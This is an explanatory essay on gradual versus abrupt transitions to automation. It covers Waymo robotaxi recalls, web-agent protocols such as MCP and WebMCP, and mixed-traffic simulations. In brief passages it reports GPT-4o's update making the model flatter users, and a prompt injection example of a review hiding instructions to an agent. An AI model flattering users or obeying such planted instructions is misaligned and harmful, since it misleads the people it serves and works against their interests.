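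Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, which could hide a bad one. If an update doubled the crash rate for 10 million miles, the rate over all 271 million miles would rise by less than 4 percent. The figures cover five metropolitan areas, so the newest cities are missing, and they exclude freeways, where some of the worst failures of 2026 took place.

Electrek questions the benchmark because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis can still use that average, since it needs to know how they compare with its existing traffic. But a government deciding whether to ban human driving would need a comparison with careful, sober drivers, whom the ban would also take off the road.

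### Failures that a small fleet doesn't reveal

The argument from small doses depends on faults showing up while the fleet is still small. Faults that affect one car at a time will do so. If a car mishandles one type of junction once in a million miles, ten million miles of driving will almost certainly expose the problem. But some faults appear only when many cars meet the same event at the same time, and a small fleet can drive for years without showing them.

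On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But in uncertain cases a car could send a request for confirmation to a remote worker, and so many cars did this at once that the requests piled up. Cars stood in the road waiting for answers, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo said it had adopted these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

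For example, suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and every car asks for help once every ten minutes during a power cut. A fleet of 100 cars sends 10 requests a minute, and nobody waits. A fleet of 1,000 cars running the same software sends 100 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 80 every minute. Asking for help was a sensible precaution in the pilot, but it causes the jam in the larger fleet, and a longer pilot would not have revealed this.

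Something similar happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. As they left, robotaxis blocked intersections and delayed some people by over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks. A city has only a few such nights a year, so adding cars makes a bad night worse without giving the company more nights to learn from.

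Other failures were common enough to show up early but continued after the first repair. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In some circumstances Waymo's cars stopped but set off again too soon, according to the company's filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the filing. Yet Austin's school district documented repeated violations even after software recalls, according to CarPro, citing Reuters.

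The same thing happened with freeway construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo took the cars off freeways and began releasing a fix on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. After the cars returned to freeways, there were eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo pulled onto the shoulder to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives these figures from the recall documents and earlier reports.

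California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the order will stand until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. It recalled them again because they did not reliably stay stopped when police directed them with hand signals.

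Gradual entry limited the harm from this fault. The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, the state acted within two days of the last three, and the taxis kept running on city streets. A country that had changed all its cars at once could not have pulled back so easily. But gradual entry did not guarantee that the company would learn the right lesson the first time. Construction crews had already been exposed to the fault in the spring, and the company had said it was fixed.

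### One update, thousands of drivers

Human drivers learn and forget separately, so their mistakes are partly independent. Suppose one driver in a hundred would misread a badly marked lane closure. If drivers judged independently, three in a row would all misread it about one time in a million. The true figure is higher because drivers follow the car in front. Cars that run the same software are likely to interpret the same cones the same way, so if the first goes wrong, the next two probably will too. In one of the November incidents, three Waymos entered the same closure on Highway 101.

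Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, whereas no government could teach thousands of human drivers a new rule in a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, the company changed its operations the same day. The later recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

But people on the road have to adjust to good updates as well as bad ones. When thousands of cars change how they merge or how long they wait at a crossing, everyone who has learned to anticipate them wakes up the next morning with outdated expectations. This is a small flag day for the people around them, because all the machines adopt a new convention on the same date, even though their share of traffic hasn't changed. Software updates usually come with none of the preparation that Sweden made for its switch.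 *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes San Franciscans' surprise when the long-cautious taxis became assertive.

Chatbots arrived gradually over several years, but they have had flag days of this kind too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind most of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The company found that in a matter of days the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. Some of its testers had felt something was off, but the measurements looked good. OpenAI started to reverse the update within days of releasing it.

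Companies could make updates gradual by sending each new version to a few cars first and comparing them with the rest. But this would delay repairs for dangerous faults, which ought to reach every car quickly, and for a while the street would contain two kinds of robotaxi that look the same and drive differently. It seems sensible to send urgent repairs to every car at once and to introduce changes of driving style in stages, with notice to the city. Staging would not have prevented the jam during the power cut, though, because too few cars would have had the new software to fill the queue and reveal the problem.

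### Drift

Another objection to gradual change is that it has no moment at which a society decides, so it can lead somewhere nobody chose. Unlike the earlier objections, which concern faults, this one would apply even if the machines worked well.

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less and face less pressure to look after them. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies that profit from AI use the money to lobby for rules that favour it.

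A city could drift in a similar way with robotaxis, though the stakes are smaller. Cheap robotaxis draw passengers from buses, so the council cuts bus routes, which sends more people to the robotaxis. Fewer teenagers learn to drive. Engineers redesign junctions for the vehicles that now use them most. After twenty years, human driving may be impractical even though nobody proposed ending it.

California's procedure shows how this could happen in an orderly way. The Public Utilities Commission set its criteria for paid robotaxi service in a formal 2020 decision, and its staff approved a Waymo filing under them in August 2026, according to the commission's letter. Reviews like this are designed to assess whether one company is ready for its next step, not how many driverless cars the state wants.

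A flag day forces that question, though it doesn't ensure that the public gets the answer it prefers. Sweden's parliament overrode the voters, but Swedes at least knew that a decision was being made, who was making it and when it would take effect.

Under gradual entry, a legislature could require a review each time the machine share of a city's traffic doubles. Starting from one mile in 4,400, the share would reach half of all traffic after about 11 doublings, so the city would have about 11 chances to decide whether to continue. Each doubling would also add roughly as much new driving as all the earlier ones together, giving each review new evidence to consider. To keep the reviews from becoming a formality, permission to expand could lapse unless someone renews it.

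The triggers that exist today mostly respond to harm. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave and stay out of zones closed during an emergency. A company whose cars break this rule can have its permit restricted or suspended. A service that never broke a rule could replace the buses without setting off any of these triggers. A threshold based on the machine share would detect that, but it needs mileage figures, and IIHS found that only Waymo provided them, and did so voluntarily.

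## The case for separate machine channels beside the human ones

Robotaxis have to follow rules made for human drivers because a city can't build them their own streets, but a website can add a separate channel for software much more cheaply. People keep using the same pages, while agents search, fill a basket or pay through the machine channel. Nobody has to set a date for the change, because each site can open its channel at any time.

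In the coordination game, the site acts as a translator, using one convention with people and another with agents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to run both and how badly agents do with only the human pages.

### One train ticket, three routes

Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Tuesday that arrives before ten. The agent could start with a screenshot of the rail company's page. A model finds the box for the departure station and chooses where to click, and the agent types "Leeds". It then takes another screenshot to see what happened, and moves on to the destination, the date and the fare.

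A screenshot leaves out anything the page isn't displaying, such as the options in a closed menu. A changed button label, an unexpected pop-up or an unusual calendar can confuse the agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step booking right 99 percent of the time and never notices its mistakes, it gets the whole booking right only 82 percent of the time.

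The agent could instead read the page's underlying code. A browser holds each page as a tree of elements called the DOM, which includes the closed menu's options. The agent can press a button in the tree without working out where it is on the screen. But the tree also contains a lot of layout code unrelated to trains, and if a programmer rebuilds the site with newer tools, the tree can change completely while the page looks the same to people. Some agents read the accessibility tree, a shorter version that browsers prepare for the screen readers blind people use, but its usefulness depends on how well the site's developers labeled the page.

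On the third route, the site declares a function, such as *find_trains*, and lists its inputs: two stations, a date and a latest arrival time. The agent supplies them and receives a list of trains and fares. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates the difference with an appointment form. To book a slot for Tuesday at 2 p.m., an agent either works through about 40 page elements or picks from three declared functions.

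This route can fail in other ways. The site may have no function for applying a railcard discount. A function's description may be wrong or dishonest, so one described as holding a seat actually buys it. The results can also include text from strangers, such as a station review containing hidden instructions to the agent. This trick, called prompt injection, also works on the other two routes.

### The argument for building the web for agents

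Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argue that researchers have put too much work into teaching agents to use human pages and too little into building better interfaces for them. One reason is cost, since a page's tree of elements can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for. At $2 per million tokens, reading such a tree at each of 20 steps costs about $40 per task. This is an extreme case at mid-2025 prices, but a person doing the same task would pay no token charges.

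The programming interfaces (web APIs) that many sites already have don't solve the problem. Developers built them for other programs, and they usually offer fewer actions than the page does. They can also be more dangerous, because an agent with a powerful access key may bypass the password prompt that would have stopped it on the page.

A better reason for separation is that sharing an interface with agents can make a site worse for people. Agents load pages over and over, which can slow the site down for everyone. Site owners respond with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, and as agents improve, the puzzles become harder for people too. With a separate interface, a site could queue agents and limit how many it serves at once, so human visitors don't have to compete with them.

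Lù and colleagues want this interface to work the same way on every site. It should be safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to maintain, and it should send agents only the information they need. A person should be able to pause the agent and change the task halfway through. They deliberately offer no prototype, so they leave open whether one interface could suit a shop, a hospital and a rail company.

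### How the protocols differ

The best-known machine channel is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It connects an assistant to outside tools, such as a database or a calendar. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool, the software sends the call in a standard message format, and the server returns the result. A rail company with an MCP server could sell the ticket without the agent opening its website.

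MCP standardises the messages but lets each server define its own tools. Lù and colleagues point out that one code-hosting service's server may require the owner and repository to fetch a file, while another's requires a project number. Two rail companies could likewise both use MCP but have functions that don't match. A language model can usually handle the differences by reading the tool descriptions, but then it is interpreting text again, though much less than on a web page.

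Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents send tasks to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and address. An agent that receives a task may work on it for hours and ask questions before it delivers a result, and it doesn't have to reveal which tools it used. Calling a tool through MCP is usually a single request in a fixed format, without this back-and-forth.

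The Agent Network Protocol is more ambitious. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which any agent could find any other, prove its identity and do business with it, even if the two shared no data format. The first agent states its needs in ordinary language and suggests some formats. The second accepts, refuses or makes a counter-offer. Once they agree, each generates code for the chosen format, and they test it together before exchanging real data. This is slow, so agents are supposed to save and share the agreements. A person has to approve risky actions such as transferring money.

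Chang and colleagues expect agents to replace traditional software completely and regard browsing by agents as a stopgap. Their white paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. A format that two programs had only just agreed on would also be hard for anyone else to inspect.

VOIX and WebMCP put the machine channel inside the human page. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) introduced VOIX, which lets a developer add two new kinds of tag to the page's code. A *tool* tag declares an action, and a *context* tag gives the agent information it may need, such as what is already in the basket. The user's request goes straight to the AI model of their choice, so the website doesn't receive it, and the model receives only the site data that the site has put in the tags.

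WebMCP, a proposed browser feature from engineers at Google and Microsoft, works similarly. The page registers its functions with the browser, the browser passes the list to the agent, and each call runs inside the open page. A developer can write a function in JavaScript or create one by adding annotations to an ordinary form (Google Chrome, 2026). WebMCP borrows MCP's way of describing tools but is a separate system.

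| Protocol | Who communicates | What the agent needs first | How it would get the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An assistant and a tool | The server's address | Calls the rail company's server |
| Agent2Agent | Two agents | The other agent's card | Gives the task to a travel company's agent |
| Agent Network Protocol | Two agents that may share no format | The other's web domain, or a search service | Agrees a format with the rail company's agent, then books |
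| VOIX and WebMCP | An agent and a web page | The page open in a browser | Calls a function on the booking page |

The protocols can work together. The travel company's agent, for example, might receive the task through Agent2Agent and buy the ticket through MCP.

### The VOIX study

To test whether ordinary developers could use VOIX, Schultze and colleagues held a three-day event for 16 people, some with little or no experience of web development. All six teams produced a working application, including a graphic design tool, a fitness planner and a project management tool. In the design tool, a user could click on a shape and say "rotate this by 45 degrees". The participants gave VOIX an average of 72 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is typical.

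They found the tags easy, but choosing the functions was harder. A function that copies a single click saves little time, while one that does a whole job fails when the user wants something slightly different. A rail company would face the same choice between *select_date* and *book_cheapest_return*.

Schultze and colleagues then timed 11 tasks on three of these applications. They compared VOIX with Comet, a commercial browser agent from Perplexity, and with BrowserGym, a research system for web agents.

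| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blue triangle | 2.3 s | 27.2 s | 25.3 s |
| Rotate a triangle | 1.1 s | 89.1 s | failed |
| Create a week's training plan | 14.4 s | 229.5 s | 1,271 s |
| Start the first day of the plan | 1.1 s | failed | 26.3 s |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 6.9 s |
| Copy a task to another project | 2.7 s | 61.9 s | failed |

On the tasks it finished, Comet typically took about 14 times as long as VOIX. BrowserGym typically took about 7 times as long.

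The size of the advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers timed each task once per system, and the three systems didn't use the same model, so some of the gap may come from the models. The developers had also just built these applications around VOIX functions. Still, the main reason for the gap is that VOIX needs fewer steps. With VOIX, an agent can create a training plan in one call, while an agent working through the page has to add the exercises one by one and check each result.

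### Who had adopted what by late 2026

MCP has the broadest support. Farolino (2026), a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that settled on it. Agents can also use MCP tools from the e-commerce company Shopify to search hundreds of millions of listings, then hand over to the merchant for payment, according to its *Build commerce agents with UCP*.

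WebMCP went from a browser experiment to live shops within one summer. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, made WebMCP available in April 2026 to agents that use its hosted browsers. Chrome opened a public trial in June. In August, Shopify added ten functions to every shop built with its standard template language, and OpenAI enabled the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app to use such functions. Cloudflare also previewed a service that inserts such functions into pages as they pass through its network. Shopify added functions for checkout in September, and the payments company PayPal announced support for its merchants in *WebMCP is here* (2026).

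Companies like Shopify can change a large part of the web in a day. Shopify's merchants gained a machine channel without designing or installing one. Search Engine Journal points out that Shopify therefore chose the channel's first functions and wrote their descriptions.

Browser support is much narrower. The Search Engine Journal article found none in Firefox or Safari, and WebKit, the team behind Safari's engine, opposes the proposal. WebMCP is still a draft from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards. The consortium's architecture reviewers had not reached agreement by 21 September, according to their public review record, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026).

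By early August, pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript functions about 172 million times. Farolino put the number of annotated forms at about 20,000, though the minutes of a call that week record a couple of million. These figures don't measure use, because a page registers its functions when it loads, whether or not an agent is there to call them. Search Engine Journal found no counts of completed tasks or purchases.

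### IPv4 and IPv6

The internet's two address systems are a precedent for running human and machine channels side by side. The older system, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices that would need one, so engineers published the first specification of its successor, IPv6, in December 1995. A machine that has only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. The engineers ruled out a flag day and planned for most machines to run both.

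A phone that runs both IPv4 and IPv6 has an address of each kind. To reach a website, it looks up the site's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses in the internet's directory. It usually tries IPv6 first. If no connection forms within about a quarter of a second, it tries IPv4 as well and keeps whichever connects first. The user doesn't notice any of this. Where a network has only IPv6, a translator at its edge connects it to sites that have only IPv4.

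This arrangement has worked for about thirty years, but the change is still incomplete. By 2025 nearly half of Google's users were reaching it over IPv6. The central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but IPv4 stayed in use because internet providers could put many customers behind one address and buy addresses from each other.

Running two systems avoids mismatches, but it also removes most of the pressure to complete the change. Suppose 2 percent of a shop's customers have only IPv4. If the shop drops IPv4, it saves a little engineering work but loses 2 percent of its sales, so it keeps both IPv4 and IPv6. As long as shops support both, those customers have no reason to change.

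The lack of an end date matters less for machine channels, because nobody needs the human pages to disappear. But the precedent is less reassuring about content, because IPv4 and IPv6 deliver the same page, while a page for people and a set of functions for agents can differ. A phone can also use whichever address works, but a person can't switch to the machine channel when the human page is bad.

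### Keeping two versions the same

If the rail company adds a refundable fare to its page but not to *find_trains*, an agent will tell travellers that no such fare exists. Schultze and colleagues regard this kind of drift as a serious risk for large, old websites. Information can also be missing from the human side. One of the W3C reviewers described a demonstration in which the developer had written a field's minimum and maximum into the instructions for the model. Those limits belonged in the form itself, where they would also have applied to people.

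The WebKit team would avoid the problem by having one version for humans and agents. In a statement quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, it argues that if agents find a page hard to use, the page's own labels are at fault. The team would improve HTML, the code web pages are written in, and ARIA, the extra labels screen readers rely on. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, wants every change made for AI to follow this approach. For example, a rail company that labels its date field properly helps both blind travellers and agents.

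Farolino replies that Apple's own assistant, Siri, controls Mac applications through declared functions, even though Mac applications are known for good accessibility. Yoav Weiss of Shopify doubts that HTML could have a standard label for everything a shop does, from showing a product in another colour to searching its returns policy. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, adds that an HTML rich enough to describe every action with its inputs and results would itself be a machine channel.

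Sharing one set of labels between people and agents could make those labels worse for people. According to the W3C TAG, some developers are already filling ARIA labels with text meant for agents. That text could clutter what a screen reader reads aloud, and a separate channel would give developers somewhere else to put it.

The most promising compromise is to build each action once and let both people and agents use it. In Shopify's shopping cart, the agent's functions run the same code as the storefront's controls, so the cart opens on the shopper's screen when an agent adds something. Annotating an existing form works similarly and would suit a ticket search well. The form's description for agents can still go out of date, but the fares and rules can't differ between people and agents because both use the same code. A separate MCP server takes more effort to keep consistent with the human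 interface.

### What people can't see

One W3C reviewer objected that WebMCP promises collaboration between people and agents but gives its information only to the agent. Google Chrome says WebMCP's functions run visibly on the page, which builds trust. Both descriptions can be accurate. If a function's description recommended first class, a traveller using an agent would see a first-class ticket appear in the basket but not the recommendation.

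The page can't fully protect the traveller from a dishonest site. The WebMCP specification doesn't guarantee that a function does what its description says. A site can mark a function as read-only, but the agent has to trust that label. The draft also names a method for pausing to ask the user, but Nabors (2026) says in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the draft doesn't yet define how the method works. OpenAI therefore treats the functions and their results as untrusted and runs a safety check on every call.

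When an agent works through an MCP server, there may be no page for a person to watch. It seems sensible to keep the human page for steps that are hard to undo, even when an agent has done all the earlier steps. In Shopify's checkout, for example, the agent prepares the order and the buyer confirms it.

### Whether the human pages would decay

If most customers use agents, companies may stop maintaining their human pages. Nabors expects the web to become a fallback for people while they switch to agents. Much of the cost of a good website doesn't depend on how many people use it. If people's share of visits falls from 90 percent to 10 percent and total traffic stays the same, that part of the cost per human visit rises ninefold. The company could respond by fixing faults more slowly, dropping features or charging people who book for themselves.

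England's railways faced a similar change in 2023, when train companies proposed closing most of their station ticket offices, which by then sold only about one ticket in eight. Passenger groups received some 750,000 responses, and the government dropped the plan that October. It would be harder to rally people against a booking website that got slightly worse each year, because nobody has to announce such a change. Those who depended on the site would mostly be people who can't or don't want to use an agent.

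Companies also have some incentive to keep web pages for people, because they can use them to show adverts and extra offers and to keep their brand visible. Shopify supports agents that work in an open page partly for this reason. But a page kept for adverts might not be pleasant to use.

Regulators could deal with the worst of this by requiring essential services to offer the same fares, choices and refunds in both channels. They could also check now and then that a person without an agent can still finish a booking. The requirement would be much easier to enforce while most people still use the human pages and would notice if those pages got worse.

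### Sites that refuse agents, and agents that don't need the help

A machine channel helps only where the site wants agents to visit. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over people shopping through Perplexity's Comet browser, and won an order to keep Comet out. Amazon lost the order on appeal in August 2026, but the case continues. A retailer that makes money from adverts and recommendations has good reason to offer agents no functions, or only functions that lead to its preferred products.

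If an agent can also use the human page, a site gains little by making its machine channel worse than its human one. When *find_trains* leaves out the cheapest fares, the agent can look for them on the page, as a traveller would, unless the site can block agents from its pages.

The same ability weakens the original case for machine channels. In 2023 the benchmark WebArena tested agents on working copies of shops, forums and other sites. The best agent completed 14 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent for people. At that success rate, agents seemed to need a separate channel to be useful at all.

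Agents have since become much better at some human pages. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) reports a checkout test in which an agent using the ordinary page succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts and one using WebMCP succeeded in all 60. Four failures are too few to show a difference in reliability, because if the two methods were equally reliable, all four would still occur with the same method about one time in eight. Shopify also designed both the WebMCP functions and the test. Checkouts are among the most standardised pages on the web, so agents may do worse on an unfamiliar railway site.

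The clearer differences were in speed and cost. WebMCP took 10.3 seconds per attempt instead of 27.4, and cost 58 percent less. Levin reports a larger gap in his company's benchmark, where agents working through the page used roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens and took 4 to 5 times as long. Such savings matter a lot to a company that handles millions of purchases, and simple functions might let people run a small, cheap model on their own device. These are reasons to add a machine channel where traffic is heavy, but they don't show that the web must be rebuilt for agents.

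Skilled agents could therefore slow the spread of machine channels, much as address sharing slowed the spread of IPv6. A small museum whose booking page already works for agents has little reason to build and maintain a separate machine channel. Large shops and payment companies will probably have machine channels, while agents keep clicking through smaller sites for many years.

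## Does a partly automated road work worse than either extreme?

An agent can click through one shop's pages and call functions on another's because the sites hardly affect each other. Cars on a shared road affect each other constantly, so roads are a harder test of whether a half-finished transition does harm. Supporters of gradual entry expect benefits to begin with the first automated car. Those who want machine-only roads expect most of the benefit to come late, and Changing Lanes predicts a "50% Problem", in which traffic gets worse before it gets better.

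Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and most of those measure throughput and travel time rather than crashes.

### One lane of traffic

A lane's capacity depends on the headway, the time between the fronts of two successive cars passing a point. The number of cars per hour is the 3,600 seconds in an hour divided by the average headway, so a lane carries 2,000 cars an hour if human drivers keep an average headway of 1.8 seconds.

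Suppose an automated car can follow at a headway of 0.6 seconds, but only behind another automated car, which radios a warning before it brakes. Behind a human driver it keeps 1.8 seconds, as human drivers do. If the cars are in random order and a fraction *p* of them are automated, then a fraction *p*² of headways are 0.6 seconds, and the average headway is 1.8 − 1.2*p*² seconds.

| Machine share | Short headways | Average headway | Cars per hour |
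|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.80 s | 2,000 |
| 30% | 9% | 1.69 s | 2,130 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.50 s | 2,400 |
| 70% | 49% | 1.21 s | 2,970 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.83 s | 4,350 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 s | 6,000 |

Automating the first half of the cars brings 10 percent of the total gain in capacity, and automating the last tenth brings about 40 percent. Capacity never falls below the 2,000 cars of the all-human lane.

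The gains come late because the automated cars are randomly mixed with the others. If they drove in long groups instead, nearly half the headways on a half-automated road would be short, and the lane would carry about 3,000 cars an hour instead of 2,400.

The finding that capacity never dips depends on a different assumption, that an automated car follows a person as closely as another person would. A cautious car might stay 2.4 seconds behind a human driver because it can't predict what that driver will do. The average headway is then 1.8 + 0.6*p* − 1.8*p*² seconds. Capacity falls to about 1,950 vehicles an hour when one sixth of cars are automated and returns to 2,000 when one third are. If the cautious car stays 3 seconds behind, capacity falls to about 1,850 when one quarter of cars are automated and recovers when half are.

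In this kind of model, the low point always comes before automated cars reach a 50 percent share, provided an all-machine lane carries more cars than an all-human one. So if the worst stage lies between 45 and 55 percent, as Changing Lanes predicts, something other than following distance has to cause it.

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, found the same pattern of late gains in a more detailed simulation. They used recordings from a California freeway to train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They then mixed cars driven by this program with simulated human drivers who followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Capacity was 1,596 vehicles an hour with no automated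 cars, 1,609 with 25 percent automated, 1,614 with 50 percent, 1,632 with 75 percent and 1,716 with full automation. The step from 75 percent to full automation accounted for 70 percent of the total increase.

The total increase was only 7.5 percent, compared with 200 percent in the headway example, because these cars aimed for a 1.5-second gap whatever was in front of them. The choice of gap mattered more than the share of automated cars. When all the cars were automated and 60 percent of them aimed for a 1-second gap, capacity was 1,773. When 60 percent aimed for 2 seconds, it was 1,508, which is lower than with no automated cars.

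### Slow traffic and fast traffic

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, estimated following distances from real driving instead of choosing them. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each of more than 10 million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, some of them from Waymo's cars. They analyzed four pairings separately: a human driver following a human driver, a human driver following an automated vehicle, an automated vehicle following a human driver, and an automated vehicle following another automated vehicle. Then they simulated a single lane with different mixtures of human-driven and automated vehicles.

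At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the automated cars kept longer headways than the human drivers did, so an all-automated lane carried fewer vehicles than an all-human one. Mixed lanes carried fewer still, because automated cars left long gaps behind human drivers. This is the clearest evidence in these simulations that a partly automated road can work worse than either extreme. At 20 and 30 metres per second, the automated cars followed more closely than human drivers did, and flow rose with the share of automated cars.

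The extra capacity appears when traffic is moving well and disappears in a jam, which is awkward for a city. In a ring-road simulation by Lyu and colleagues, the all-automated stream carried the least traffic once added vehicles had congested the road.

Some of the difference between speeds may come from where the data was recorded. Many of the high-speed recordings of automated cars come from highways, where any driver might follow more closely, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the car from that of the road. Their model also has no lane changes or merges.

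### Stop-and-go waves

Putting automated cars next to each other generally raised traffic flow at the higher speeds and intermediate shares of automated cars, but it also made stop-and-go waves worse.

These waves form when a driver slows slightly, the next driver slows a little more, and cars far behind end up stopping. If each car magnifies the change in speed by 1.3 percent, 99 followers magnify it about 3.6 times. In the simulated lines of 100 vehicles, individual cars reacted mildly, but small overreactions multiplied when many automated cars followed one another. In the mixtures most prone to waves, one run in twenty magnified a disturbance by about 3.5 times or more at 10 metres per second. That threshold was 1.4 times at 20 metres per second and close to 1 at 30.

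This matters for reserved lanes, which put automated vehicles one behind another. Such a lane could carry more traffic than a mixed lane until something disturbs the flow, then break down more sharply. Longer gaps between cars would reduce capacity and might not fix the problem. According to Lyu and colleagues, the cars need to respond better to changes in the speed of the car ahead, and tests need to include slow disturbances that last a minute or more, which short trials can miss.

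Field experiments suggest that a few well-programmed cars can instead calm the traffic around them. In work published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track. Traffic waves formed without any obstacle or lane change, and controlling the speed of a single car was enough to dampen them. The benefit appeared with under 5 percent of the cars automated, a far lower share than the headway example would suggest, because one steady car can smooth the flow for everyone behind it without coordinating with another machine.

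A ring track has no exits, though, and nobody can overtake the steady car. Lyu and colleagues cite a later study in which a wave-removal strategy performed differently on a ring and on a straight road. They also cite experiments in which commercially available adaptive cruise control, which automatically follows the car ahead, often amplified disturbances, especially at low speeds. Whether the first 5 percent of automated cars help or harm traffic may therefore depend mostly on whether their makers designed them to damp waves. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to do so, since most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind.

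### Booking a path through a junction

Junctions offer larger gains from coordination, and the best-known proposal for them would replace traffic lights with bookings. In the version that Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, built on, it works like this:

1. As an automated car approaches, it radios a computer that manages the junction. It gives its size, speed and expected arrival time, and the lanes it wants to enter and leave by.
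2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the experiments. It simulates the crossing to find which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If another booking already covers one of those tiles at the same moment, the manager refuses and the car asks again later. Otherwise the manager reserves the tiles and confirms.
4. The car has to cross as booked. A car without a booking stays out.
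5. When the car leaves the junction, it reports that it is clear.

In simulations with only automated cars, this booking system nearly eliminated delay, and the junction could handle several times as much traffic as one with lights. But human drivers can't make a booking or follow one to a fraction of a second, so Dresner and Stone put the lights back. While a lane has a green light, the manager reserves for that lane every tile its cars might use. People drive as they do now, and an automated car may cross on red if its path avoids those tiles.

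A green light for all the lanes from one direction takes up so much of the junction that automated cars on the other roads can only turn right. As the share of automated cars rose from zero to 90 percent, average delay fell only slightly. Above 90 percent, Dresner and Stone gave a green light to one lane at a time, which freed much more of the junction, and delay dropped sharply.

Much of that drop came from making human drivers wait. When they made up 5 percent of traffic, they waited far longer than the automated cars, because each lane had to wait for every other lane's turn. In light traffic they also waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights, but in heavy traffic they waited less, because the intersection would have jammed completely under ordinary lights. Average delay never rose at any stage of this simulation, so a partly automated road was never worse on average than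 one with only human drivers, but a city would still have a strong reason to get through the first 90 percent quickly.

Changing the lights from one pattern to the other would be a very small flag day. The manager freezes the old rules by refusing any booking under them that would end later than the last one already granted. It applies the new rules to everything after that booking ends, and traffic never has to stop. Unlike Swedish drivers in 1967, the human drivers only have to keep obeying the lights.

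Later research mostly left out human drivers. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020) surveyed the field and found that, with a few exceptions, booking schemes were incompatible with human-driven cars. It also pointed out problems with serving requests in the order they arrive, the method Dresner and Stone used. An ambulance at the back of a queue waits for everyone in front of it unless the manager makes an exception, and one car from a side street can interrupt a steady stream of traffic on the main road.

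### Changing one rule

The original scheme gains so little in mixed traffic because the manager has to assume that a human-driven car might be on any path with a green light. *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) changes the rule so that a green path blocks a booking only if a human-driven car is on it or approaching in its lane.

For example, suppose the northbound lanes have a green light but no cars are coming, and an automated car waiting to go east requests to cross. Under the old rule, the manager rejects the request because the northbound paths are green, but under the new rule it can approve it.

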